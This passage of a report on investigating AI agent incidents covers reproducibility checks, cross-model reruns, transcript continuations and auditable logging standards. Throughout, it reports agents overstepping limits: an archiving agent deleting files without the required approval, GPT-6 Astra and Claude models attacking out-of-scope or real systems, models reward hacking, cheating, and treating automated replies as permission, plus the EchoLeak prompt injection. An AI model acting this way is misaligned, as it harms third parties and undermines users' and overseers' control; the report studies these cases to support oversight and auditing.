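2. The seed gives random amounts of 0.1 for "ask" and 1.3 for "delete", so the totals are 2.1 and 2.3. The software should have picked "delete".
3. If the log contains "delete", the mismatch is 0. If it contains "ask", the mismatch is 2.3 − 2.1 = 0.2.
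4. The investigator averages the mismatches over many tokens, with a cap on extreme values, and compares the result with the average for runs known to be honest.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each setup. When the provider was honest, over 98% of tokens matched. They then introduced deliberate faults, such as compressing the model to 4 bits per parameter, which a provider might do to save money. Token-DiFR distinguished the compressed model from honest runs almost perfectly within 300 tokens (an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect, measured at a false-alarm rate of at most 1%). Subtler faults, such as storing some intermediate results less precisely, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

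Differences in hardware made the test less sensitive. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard version of the test could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the investigator's hardware and software matched the provider's, but not when the honest runs came from several types of GPU. For the same model, the researchers also left one honest program out of their main analysis because its results differed from vLLM's about as much as those of a faulty setup. So an investigator has to decide how much variation to accept as honest, and a wider margin lets more small faults through.

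The method also requires the model's weights, so nobody outside the provider can use it on a closed model, although a provider could check its own records. Above temperature zero, it needs the seed and the exact sampling procedure too. Without the seed, an investigator can still check whether the recorded tokens were, on average, about as probable as they should be. But detecting some faults this way takes five to ten times as many tokens, and a dishonest provider can defeat the check by adjusting the temperature. Karvonen and colleagues tested chat replies of up to 512 tokens, not agent runs, and they didn't test speculative decoding, which many providers may use.

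Another method, Activation-DiFR, is designed for cases where the seed is unavailable. The provider saves a small numerical fingerprint of the model's internal calculations as it writes, and the investigator compares it with a recomputed one. This method detected 4-bit compression from two tokens. But a matching fingerprint only shows that the model processed the text. Someone could write a false transcript by hand, run it through the model and save valid fingerprints for it.

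Recomputation also cannot verify what the tools did. In the archiving log, it could confirm that the model wrote the delete command after reading "14 files copied", but not that the tool had copied the files. Before issuing that command, the agent had already written that clearing the originals "finishes the job", so the command might have had a probability of 99% even if few runs would include that statement. To estimate how often the agent deletes files, an investigator would have to sample new runs from before the reasoning began.

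Recomputation can sometimes reveal a fault that a rerun would miss. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's servers that went unnoticed for weeks and stopped the model from choosing its most likely tokens. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. After Anthropic fixed the bug, rerunning the requests would not have reproduced those characters. But someone at the company with the weights and the recorded tokens could have recomputed the model's probabilities and seen that those characters were very unlikely.

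People could read those replies whether or not anyone could reproduce them, and the same is true of the archiving log. If an investigator ran the job 20 more times and the agent asked for permission every time, the deletion would probably be uncommon, happening in fewer than about 14% of runs (at 95% confidence). The log would still show that the agent broke the user's rule in the recorded run.

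## Can the same behaviour be reproduced on another model?

If an archiving agent deletes reports without asking, the company using it may want to know whether another model would do the same. To find out, it has to compare the models' actions rather than their tokens. Even repeated runs of one model often diverge early, and two models also assign different probabilities to each next token.

### What to compare and what to hold fixed

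| Comparison | How to run it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Same action | Give the second model the whole job many times and look for an unrequested deletion | Whether the second model ever does this |
| Same rate | Give both models the whole job many times and compare the counts | Whether one model does it more often |
| Same continuation | Copy the first model's transcript up to a chosen point and have each model continue it | What each model does in a situation that the first model reached |

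Both models should have the same instructions, tools, files and harness, and someone has to restore the folder before each run. Each model needs its own chat template, so "the same input" means the same messages, correctly formatted for each model.

A shared harness can still favour one model. If it fails to recognise the second model's tool calls, as happened with Kimi K2 in vLLM, the investigator may mistake the software fault for caution on the model's part. Running a harmless version of the job, such as copying files, would show whether the tools work.

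The second model may also lack the skill to reproduce the behaviour. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test in which models had to take over a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If an Astra agent had taken over the network without permission, rerunning the job on Sol would not have reproduced the takeover, even if Sol had tried.

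### How many runs it takes

A rare behaviour can easily fail to appear in a small number of runs. If a model deletes files without asking in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing at least one such deletion in *n* independent runs is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 18% for 20 runs and 63% for 100. An investigator needs at least 299 runs for a 95% chance.

Comparing two rates also takes more runs than one might expect. Suppose that one model deletes files in 6 of 20 runs and another in 2 of 20. The first looks three times as dangerous. Fisher's exact test asks how often a gap this large would arise if the model made no difference. It treats the eight deletions as fixed and considers every way of distributing them among the 40 runs. The chance that one particular model gets six or more is

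[C(20,6) × C(20,2) + C(20,7) × C(20,1) + C(20,8) × C(20,0)] / C(40,8) ≈ 0.118

where C(*a*,*b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* runs from *a*. Either model could have been the one with more deletions, so the two-sided *p* is twice this, or about 0.24. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time, so the counts don't establish a difference. They don't establish that the models are equally safe either. If the same proportions held over 60 runs each, with 18 deletions against 6, *p* would be about 0.01.

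These calculations assume that the runs are independent. Repeated continuations from one point in a transcript share the same earlier text, so they provide little evidence about other situations. A standard correction divides the number of samples by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of samples from each point and ρ is the correlation between them. With 40 continuations from each of five points and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 samples provide about as much information as ten independent ones.

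### Several models, the same task

In September 2026, AISI published results from a simulated security test of three OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and the test involved no live systems.

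Help Net Security doesn't report how many runs AISI did. If AISI ran Astra and Sol equally often, the smallest number of runs that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Fisher's test would then give a *p* of about 0.006, so chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. But if GPT-5.5 also had 48 runs, comparing its zero attacks with Sol's three would give a *p* of about 0.24. The evidence that Astra differs from Sol may therefore be much stronger than the evidence that Sol differs from GPT-5.5.

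How the models compare also depends on which action is counted. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra therefore looks worst on completed attacks but best on requests for permission. When AISI made the instructions clearer by stating that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet, so vague wording can't explain all of its attacks.

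AISI designed the situation to bring out this behaviour. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra first received a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task. The 29.2% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. Astra may also have noticed that its surroundings were simulated, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results.

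OpenAI's own alignment tests ranked the two models in the opposite order, with Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by a software-security company, reports that OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in one simulation of 54,218 tasks. Those are about 0.06% and 0.13% of tasks. Both rankings can be right, because OpenAI simulated a wide range of tasks and AISI looked for one kind of attack in a situation chosen to provoke it. A company choosing a model for its archive would learn more from testing the models on its own archiving job than from either result.

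Broadly defined behaviours turn up in more models. AISI counts any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to achieve a task's goal as cheating. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that, by this definition, every model AISI tested on its cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time, including Sol, which tried in 12.6% of tests. Finding that other models cheat is therefore a much weaker result than finding that they carry out this attack.

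An AISI hacking exercise provided an unplanned comparison between models. AISI ran it 122 times and later found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Scientific American reports that seven models took part and that both of Sol's actions came from a single run. An agent that has taken one such action may well take another, so runs are a better unit of comparison than actions. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine runs and Sol in one.

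None of the other five models did this, but that is weaker evidence than it seems. If AISI divided the runs evenly, each model had about 17. A model that misbehaves in 16% of runs would have about a 5% chance of not misbehaving in any of 17 runs.

### Continuing another model's transcript

Repeating a whole job hundreds of times can be impractical. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The exercises were meant to run offline, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Each run lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, so 299 repeats would take at least 2,990 hours of agent time. Starting each repeat just before the action of interest takes far less time.

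Anthropic did this for three of the incidents in an assessment it published in September. The researchers cut each transcript just before a harmful step, gave it to nine Claude models and recorded whether each model's next turn went ahead with the step. The table shows roughly how often some of them did not:

| Model continuing the transcript | Mythos 5's transcript | Internal research model's transcript | Opus 4.7's transcript |
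|---|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote it | 23% | near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | 25% | 48% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | near 0% | 48% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

Opus 5 always held back in the Mythos 5 transcript and almost never in the internal model's transcript. An investigator with only the first might have concluded that Opus 5 was safe in such situations, and one with only the second that it was unsafe.

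The models that wrote the transcripts were among the most willing to continue the actions in them. They may be more prone to these actions, which would explain why the incidents involved them. But each transcript also contains the model's own arguments for going ahead, which may persuade that model more than they persuade others. A different model might also become more cautious because the writing is unfamiliar, even if it would have behaved just as badly had it reached the same point by itself.

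The starting point also affects what the test measures. In the archiving log, an investigator could start a second model after entry 5, when the files have been copied, or after entry 6, when the agent has written that the originals are duplicates. The second model would have to find its own reason to delete the originals if it started after entry 5, but after entry 6 it would only have to accept the reason already in the log.

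An investigator who lets the models continue for several turns also has to supply tool results. Anthropic had a Claude model make them up, which adds another source of error. Anthropic also has the raw reasoning of its own models. But an outsider who wanted Claude to continue a run by GPT-5.6 Sol would have to leave out Sol's encrypted reasoning, so Claude would see Sol's actions without the reasoning behind them.

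Anthropic considers these continuations an unreliable guide to how often a model would misbehave on its own, so it also built simulated versions of the situation and ran models in them from the start. In a version of the hacking exercise with no solution inside its stated scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. It is hard to know whether they would have stopped if it had been real.

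### Do past transcripts help an auditor?

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving AI auditors examples of a behaviour helps them reproduce it. They used Petri, a program in which one model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays the user and the tools for a second model, the target. A panel of three other models then read the transcript and scored the behaviour from 1 to 10.

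The researchers used two auditors and two targets, with about 20 runs for each combination. In some runs, the auditor could read transcripts of the target taking a related test, sorted by whether it had shown the behaviour. In others, it could browse a real codebase, which earlier work suggested would make the situation more realistic. These are the average scores for reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task:

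| Auditor | Target | Nothing extra | Past transcripts | Codebase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Giving auditors past transcripts together with the abstract of the paper that introduced the related test seemed to help a great deal. Most of the improvement remained when Slater and colleagues supplied only the abstract. The transcripts still seemed to add something, particularly when Grok 4.5 was the target.

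The effect also disappeared when the researchers described reward hacking in different terms, using instructions from another study. Neither resource had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours they tested, compliance with harmful requests and sycophancy (supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user).

The abstract may have worked because the auditor could learn from it what kind of situation to build, a coding task that can't be completed honestly. If so, an investigator trying to reproduce the archiving agent's deletion should focus more on recreating the circumstances, such as a folder still full of originals after a successful copy, than on collecting examples of past deletions. But the study tested only one way of presenting transcripts, and more detailed notes on them might help more.

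The scores in the table also depend heavily on the auditor. With nothing extra, Grok 4.5 as a target scored 1.7 with one auditor and 4.8 with the other. With Grok 4.5 as the auditor, the two targets differed by only 0.9. Someone who audited one model with GPT-5.6 Sol and another with Grok 4.5 could mistake a difference between auditors for a difference between models.

### What rerunning reveals about causes

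In July, Anthropic reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic based this explanation on the transcripts, in which the models regularly called the internet simulated. In September, it withdrew the explanation for Mythos 5 after changing the transcript and rerunning the model.

The July explanation, that Mythos 5 acted because it thought its target was simulated, was too simple. The researchers added evidence that the target was real just before the model committed itself to a harmful plan. The share of continuations in which its reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the evidence. The model's belief did matter once the evidence was unambiguous. It abandoned its original route only when a tool's output included an explicit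 statement that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of continuations.

Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, so Anthropic tested a different explanation, that it thought it had permission:

| Change to Opus 4.7's transcript | Continuations that engaged the real target |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the target was an established business | 67% |
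| A notice from the target's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence about permission changed the behaviour a lot, while more evidence that the company was real barely changed it. A reader of the original transcript could see that Opus 4.7 had assumed it was allowed to proceed, but could not tell that a clear prohibition would have stopped it.

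Reruns can also show that a reassuring event was lucky. The internal research model broke into other organisations' systems, then recognised a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic restarted it from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed down in only 5.5% of continuations. Someone who read only the original run would naturally conclude that the model stops when it discovers a target is real. If each block of ten actions gave it another 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 43% chance of doing so within 100 actions, but if its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never have stopped.

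In another test, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time if three of its own turns followed it. This may be relevant to the archiving agent, whose instruction to ask before deleting could be hundreds of entries old by the time it is about to delete something.

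The same method could test the archiving agent's stated reason for the deletion. An investigator could change entry 5 to report that two of the 14 files had failed to copy, remove the reasoning that followed, and have the model continue. If the model still deleted all 14 originals, the claim that they were duplicates would be hard to believe.

However, edits have side effects. Anthropic tested what would make the internal research model back down more often by writing the opening of the model's next piece of reasoning. An opening that declared the target real raised the rate of backing down from 5.5% to 100%, but a neutral opening also raised it, to 14%. Without the neutral opening, some of the effect of adding any text would have looked like an effect of the content. Anthropic also relied on AI graders to label the results. It says that in practice it trusts reruns less than written reasoning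 and answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have less experience interpreting reruns.

### METR's case for access

Only someone who can run the model can do these experiments. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR argued that independent researchers should lead investigations of serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access it thinks they need:

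- the ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct what happened
- interviews with the company's staff
- the ability to search the training data with AI classifiers, for instance to count similar incidents during training

METR wants investigators to establish what motivated the agents, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A transcript can provide evidence about motives, but it can't show what an agent would have done in other circumstances or whether a fix developed after the run would work.

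Running the finished model won't reveal how it came to behave that way, so METR also wants access to the training data. For a more thorough investigation, it suggests retraining the model without some of the data and checking whether the behaviour changes. Even full access may not be enough to explain the behaviour. Anthropic searched its own training for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

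METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts first. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR covering its four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and gives METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic calls the access wide-ranging but doesn't specify in its announcement whether METR can run the models.

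### An event that never happens again

Investigators can establish many of those basic facts without a rerun. They could tell from the archive's file history and the logged command that the agent deleted 14 reports, even if 20 reruns produced no deletion. If a model deletes files in 1% of runs, a set of 20 reruns would include no deletion 82% of the time.

After its accident, AISI needed its records to find out which agents had acted against real people. It could declare a security incident and contain it without first showing that the behaviour would recur. Wijk and colleagues established much of what happened in the Hugging Face attack without access to the main model involved. A record also covers the particular people and systems affected, which no simulation can reproduce.

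A failure to reproduce an action can still help the owner decide what to do next. If the archiving agent deleted files once and then asked for permission in 299 fresh runs, the owner would still have 14 deleted reports, but might reasonably decide to add a confirmation step before deletion rather than replace the model. The reruns would have to include whatever was unusual about the original run, such as a compaction that had removed the rule.

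### When the model is no longer available

Providers eventually withdraw hosted models, and nobody can run a withdrawn model again unless its weights are kept. An announced retirement date doesn't show whether the provider will keep them. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This makes it possible to investigate those models later, but doesn't give outsiders a right to do so.

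A commitment limited to released models would also miss some of the models that matter most. The Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased OpenAI prototype, and Anthropic's fourth incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic evidently still had that version months later, because it asked the model follow-up questions. Anyone who has saved a copy of an open-weight model can keep running it, whatever the developer decides.

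A newer version of a model is a poor substitute for the original. On Mythos 5's transcript, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time and Mythos 5.1 about 85%. An investigator with only Mythos 5.1 would probably conclude that the recorded behaviour was unusual, although Mythos 5 would repeat it most of the time. Users of a model under investigation should therefore run the tests they need and save the full transcripts before it is retired.

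## What must a record contain before an auditor can rely on it?

A saved transcript is good evidence only if it covers everything relevant that the agent did and someone can check it against another source. A transcript can be easy to read without meeting either condition. Suppose the archiving agent's log had one more entry just before the deletion that read "User confirmed that the originals can go." The entry is easy to understand, but the agent's own software wrote it, so it is weak evidence that the user confirmed anything, let alone that they knew the question was about 14 particular files.

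### A claim about external emails

Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, work through an invented case. A firm's document agent can read one folder, summarise it and email documents. The firm says that a person approves every external email. On 6 March, the agent emails an attachment to a press address after a confirmation in its chat interface. The mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, logs the delivery. The authorisation server, which issues the agent's permissions, has none that matches this delivery.

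Whether this disproves the firm's claim depends on what the claim means. By the paper's definition, a claim is auditable only if the parties specify four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed, which must be obtainable, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The firm's statement doesn't specify any of them. The rewritten claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, under version 3 of a policy called P-7. Before each email was sent, a signed-in person must have approved a grant that names the recipient and includes the attachment's hash. (A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file does.) This claim is narrower than the firm's statement, since it leaves out emails without attachments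 and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. Both might surprise a client who had read the original statement.

There are three possible verdicts. The records contradict the claim if they establish a single violation. They support it only if they show that the auditor has every relevant email and that each one complied. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Here is how the verdict depends on the evidence:

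| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings include an approval step but let it email any address | Claim undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
| For one email, three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and a person approved the grant four seconds before delivery | This email complied |
| For the press email, there is a chat confirmation and a delivery, but no grant in the server's complete log | This email broke the policy, which contradicts the claim |
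| Another email has no grant in any surviving record, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email, because a person may have used the account |

The press email counts as a violation only if the server's log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have approved a grant. Otherwise, someone might have approved a grant whose record is missing, as with the email from the lost hour.

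Even then, the finding is narrow. The user may well have wanted the press to have the document. The chat interface recorded a confirmation under the user's account, but that doesn't show who clicked or what they understood. A valid grant wouldn't show that the approver had read the attachment either.

### Why the agent's own log is not enough

Yue Zhao and colleagues set three conditions that evidence must meet before it can support a claim like the firm's.

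The evidence must rule out an unrecorded violation, a requirement the paper calls coverage. If an agent's log lists two emails, both properly approved, the agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out. The log is identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't, which leaves "undecidable". An auditor can tell the two cases apart using the gateway's log because the agent doesn't write it.

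Independent evidence must also show that a person approved both the action and the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient and the attachment. If the archiving agent had asked "Shall I tidy the folder?" and the user had clicked yes, the approval wouldn't cover the permanent deletion of 14 named files. A person doesn't have to approve every action separately. The researchers defend approval in batches, partly because people who must approve every action may start to trust the agent too readily.

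The last condition is that the auditor checks completeness separately from integrity. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a hash of the one before it, which can expose later edits if an outside party holds a reference copy. A signature shows who vouched for the entries. Neither can reveal an event that nobody recorded. Yue Zhao and colleagues cite a test by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The test is small, but the result is unsurprising because a harness can chain a false entry as easily as a true one. The log is even weaker evidence if the agent itself can write to it.

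These conditions make a claim much easier to disprove than to support. One email can contradict the firm's claim about March, but supporting it requires matching every delivery that month to a grant. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient. If some emails could bypass the gateway, for example, matching all the rest wouldn't be enough.

The proofs assume that the independent records are accurate and that the audited team can't alter them. In the example, though, all three records come from departments of the same firm. This protects against a faulty agent or a careless team, but a firm determined to deceive its clients could alter every log. A client worried about that would want someone outside the firm to hold a copy. The proofs also assume that the audited team may omit an action but never invents one. Khatchadourian found that a harness logged temperature settings it never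 sent, which suggests that real logs can also contain false entries, even if nobody intends them.

Yue Zhao and colleagues haven't tried the method on a real agent, but it is easy to apply to other things that companies say:

| Claim | What would settle it | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented" | Version numbers in the run's record for the model, tools and controls, matched to the documented ones | Whether the model's documentation covers the controls |
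| "We log every external action" | A comparison, in both directions, with an independent record that every action must reach | Whether an action bypassed both records |
| "The agent follows our policy" | The policy text in force at the time, checked against the records of actions and approvals | Compliance with rules that need judgement, such as "disclose nothing that identifies a client" |

### Five things an auditor has to establish

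In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ask what a whole system must record before an auditor can reach any verdict. Their example is a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service and sends an email that discloses too much. They identify five dimensions of auditability, each of which can fail while the others hold. They also propose an Auditability Card, a short form on which developers would disclose how their system performs on each dimension. The last column summarises the sample card for Aegis, a program by some of the same researchers that checks an agent's tool calls before they run.

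| Dimension | Question | Example of a failure | What Aegis records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a database query but not what the agent asked for | Each tool call with its arguments, output, time and the decision to allow or block it |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits a blocked first attempt, so a reworded retry looks like a routine email | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls as separate states, but not delegation |
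| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | The rule requires approval, but the log has no field for approvals | The result of checking each call against set rules |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log shows a sub-agent's action but not which agent gave it the task | The immediate caller, and only part of the chain above it |
| Evidence integrity | Can we trust the record? | Someone could edit an entry without leaving a trace | Signed and hash-chained entries |

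The sixth question on the card is what happens when logs are missing or separated from the output. Aegis has no built-in way to recover them.

An auditor can't check a policy if the relevant log entries lack a field the policy depends on, however many entries there are. For example, if an archiving log doesn't record user approvals, an auditor can't use it to determine whether the agent had permission to delete anything. Codex's encrypted delegation makes responsibility similarly hard to assign, since a log may show which agent wrote to which but not what the sender asked for.

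Nian and colleagues considered making interpretability a sixth dimension, but decided that action recoverability largely covers it, because that dimension includes whether enough detail survives to reconstruct each action. But preserving detail doesn't seem to be enough to make a record understandable. People using Magentic-UI accepted wrong answers even when all the evidence they needed was on screen, and a record can preserve garbled reasoning in full. The five dimensions also don't include the ability to run the agent again. A system could therefore score well on all five even if few people can follow its record and nobody can reproduce its run.

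### Are such records practical?

The evidence in *Auditable Agents* comes in three parts, and each concerns a different stage in the life of a system.

Before deployment, developers can scan an agent's code for likely gaps. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. The researchers treat this as indirect evidence on all five dimensions, reasoning that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but a project could have many such faults and still log every action in full.

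A program such as Aegis can record each action as the agent takes it. Nian and colleagues count such a record as direct evidence for every dimension except responsibility, for which it is partial evidence. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per call, so a run with 600 tool calls would take about five seconds longer. These results are good evidence that speed is no reason to do without signed records, but much weaker evidence that Aegis would stop attacks its developers hadn't thought of.

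An auditor may have only the text that the agents produced. One method gives each agent's word choices a faint statistical pattern, which an auditor with the right keys can detect later. In tests with four to six agents working together, it assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the agent that wrote them. When all agent identifiers were removed, it attributed 21.5% to 24.5% correctly, while other methods managed at most 4.2%. Guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so this result may be no better than chance. However, the other methods scored far below that range, which suggests that the test used a stricter measure, on which guessing would score lower.

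This kind of recovery gives direct evidence only about responsibility and, to some extent, about where one action ended and another began. It can't check a policy or repair an altered record. Someone has to add the pattern while the agents are writing, so it can't help with a run whose operator never planned for lost logs. In the archiving job, it might show which agent wrote "14 reports archived, folder tidied", but not which one deleted the files.

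All three tools come from the researchers' own group, which tested each one separately. The researchers haven't yet done a complete audit of one deployed system, and they don't say what score is high enough on each dimension.

### What investigators need to explain an incident

Finding out why an agent broke a rule takes more information than finding out that it did. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, look for causes in three places: the system's design and training, the circumstances of the task, and errors in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted. They ask developers to keep the following for investigators:

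| Question | Information needed |
|---|---|
| What did the agent read, write and do? | Prompts, outside content such as web pages, reasoning, actions and timestamps |
| Did the surrounding software contribute? | Logs from each component, including filters, and a history of changes to the system |
| Did a tool contribute? | Its version, permissions and errors, and its state before, during and after use |
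| Can investigators recreate the incident? | The exact model and system version, the temperature and seed, and access to the system |

In the archiving job, records of deletions and approvals would show that the agent broke the user's rule. Investigators would also need the model's input, and a chance to rerun the model on it, to learn whether compaction was the cause.

Public information about an AI failure may not reveal its cause. In a flaw called EchoLeak, hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private information. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, and public notices described what could happen. But Ezell and colleagues point out that the notices don't explain why Copilot obeyed. It might have mistaken the instructions for a request from the user, in which case text needs better labels showing where it comes from. Or it might have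 recognised that they came from someone else and followed them anyway, in which case the model needs training to refuse. Copilot's reasoning might help show which happened, and without it people outside Microsoft can't easily judge whether the fix deals with the cause.

Researchers, companies and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 adopted a definition of auditability under which authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions as well as its actions, both during a run and afterwards. Reconstructing means working out what happened from the record, not rerunning the agent. They advise developers to log the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. They treat legibility as a separate principle, which fits the evidence better than treating it as part of the log's completeness.

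### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires considerably less than this. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. For certain biometric systems, the logs must also include at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result.

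For other high-risk systems, Article 12 has no such list. *Record-keeping*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. Article 12 doesn't expressly require logs to include a model's reasoning or to be readable, and it doesn't require outputs to be reproducible. A log full of encrypted instructions might therefore satisfy a literal reading, although a regulator could reasonably object that it does little to make the system traceable.

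Under *Article 19* of the EU AI Act, providers must keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Organisations that use these systems must also keep logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. A company that uses a hosted model may never have held the model's raw reasoning, so it would have none to keep.

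None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the date for systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products covered by separate safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The logging duty is unchanged, since its current wording matches the older text in the European Commission's *Article 12*. Commentary from before the amendment, such as IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, gives the August 2026 date.

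Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. One that screens job applicants could well qualify, while one that archives old reports probably wouldn't. The law also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. IAPP warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as evidence of this oversight, but a chart can look like better evidence than it is. Better evidence would be a named reviewer with the authority to intervene, a rule for when to do so, and a record of what happened when the system misbehaved.

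Article 12 does not give outside evaluators a right to a model's raw reasoning. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers make this reasoning available to investigators on request, and suggest secure access on the company's premises for the most sensitive material. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack got raw reasoning from OpenAI in a similar way, by agreement with the company.

### Standards still in draft

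As of late September 2026, according to Yue Zhao and colleagues, a more detailed international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final-draft stage, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. The researchers had access to neither text. They found that the other drafts describe what a system should record or enable, but not which records would settle a particular claim.

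One of those drafts comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It requires audit records that reveal tampering, and it doesn't count a confirmation in a chat window as authorisation by itself. But its minimum fields include the requested action without the details that determine its effect, so the archiving agent's log could meet that minimum by recording a request to delete files without recording which files. OWASP, a software-security organisation, asks for those details in its guidance. A draft on documentation from NIST, the US standards agency, covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems for later, so it has no defined place to describe an approval step.

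Yue Zhao and colleagues suggest that standards should bind each approval to the exact details of the action and have every deployment name an independent writer for each type of consequential action. Both changes look modest, but they matter because a company could follow the IETF's draft faithfully and still be unable to show what its users had approved.

### How much to keep

Fuller logs contain more private information and trade secrets, so a theft would expose more. An auditor with a narrow question may not need most of that information. To check the firm's emails against P-7, the auditor needs the recipients, the hashes and the times of approval and delivery, but not the attachments themselves. Yue Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend that the independent record hold only the fields the decision rule requires. This works less well for rules about content. If the policy were "send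 nothing confidential", matching hashes would prove which file the agent sent, but not whether the file was confidential.

Investigators can't know in advance which parts of a log they will need to find the cause of an incident. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to store complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an incident needs more investigation. They suggest longer storage from the outset for agents that can do riskier things, such as spend money or use someone's accounts. Incident reports could contain redacted logs, while investigators could see the full versions.

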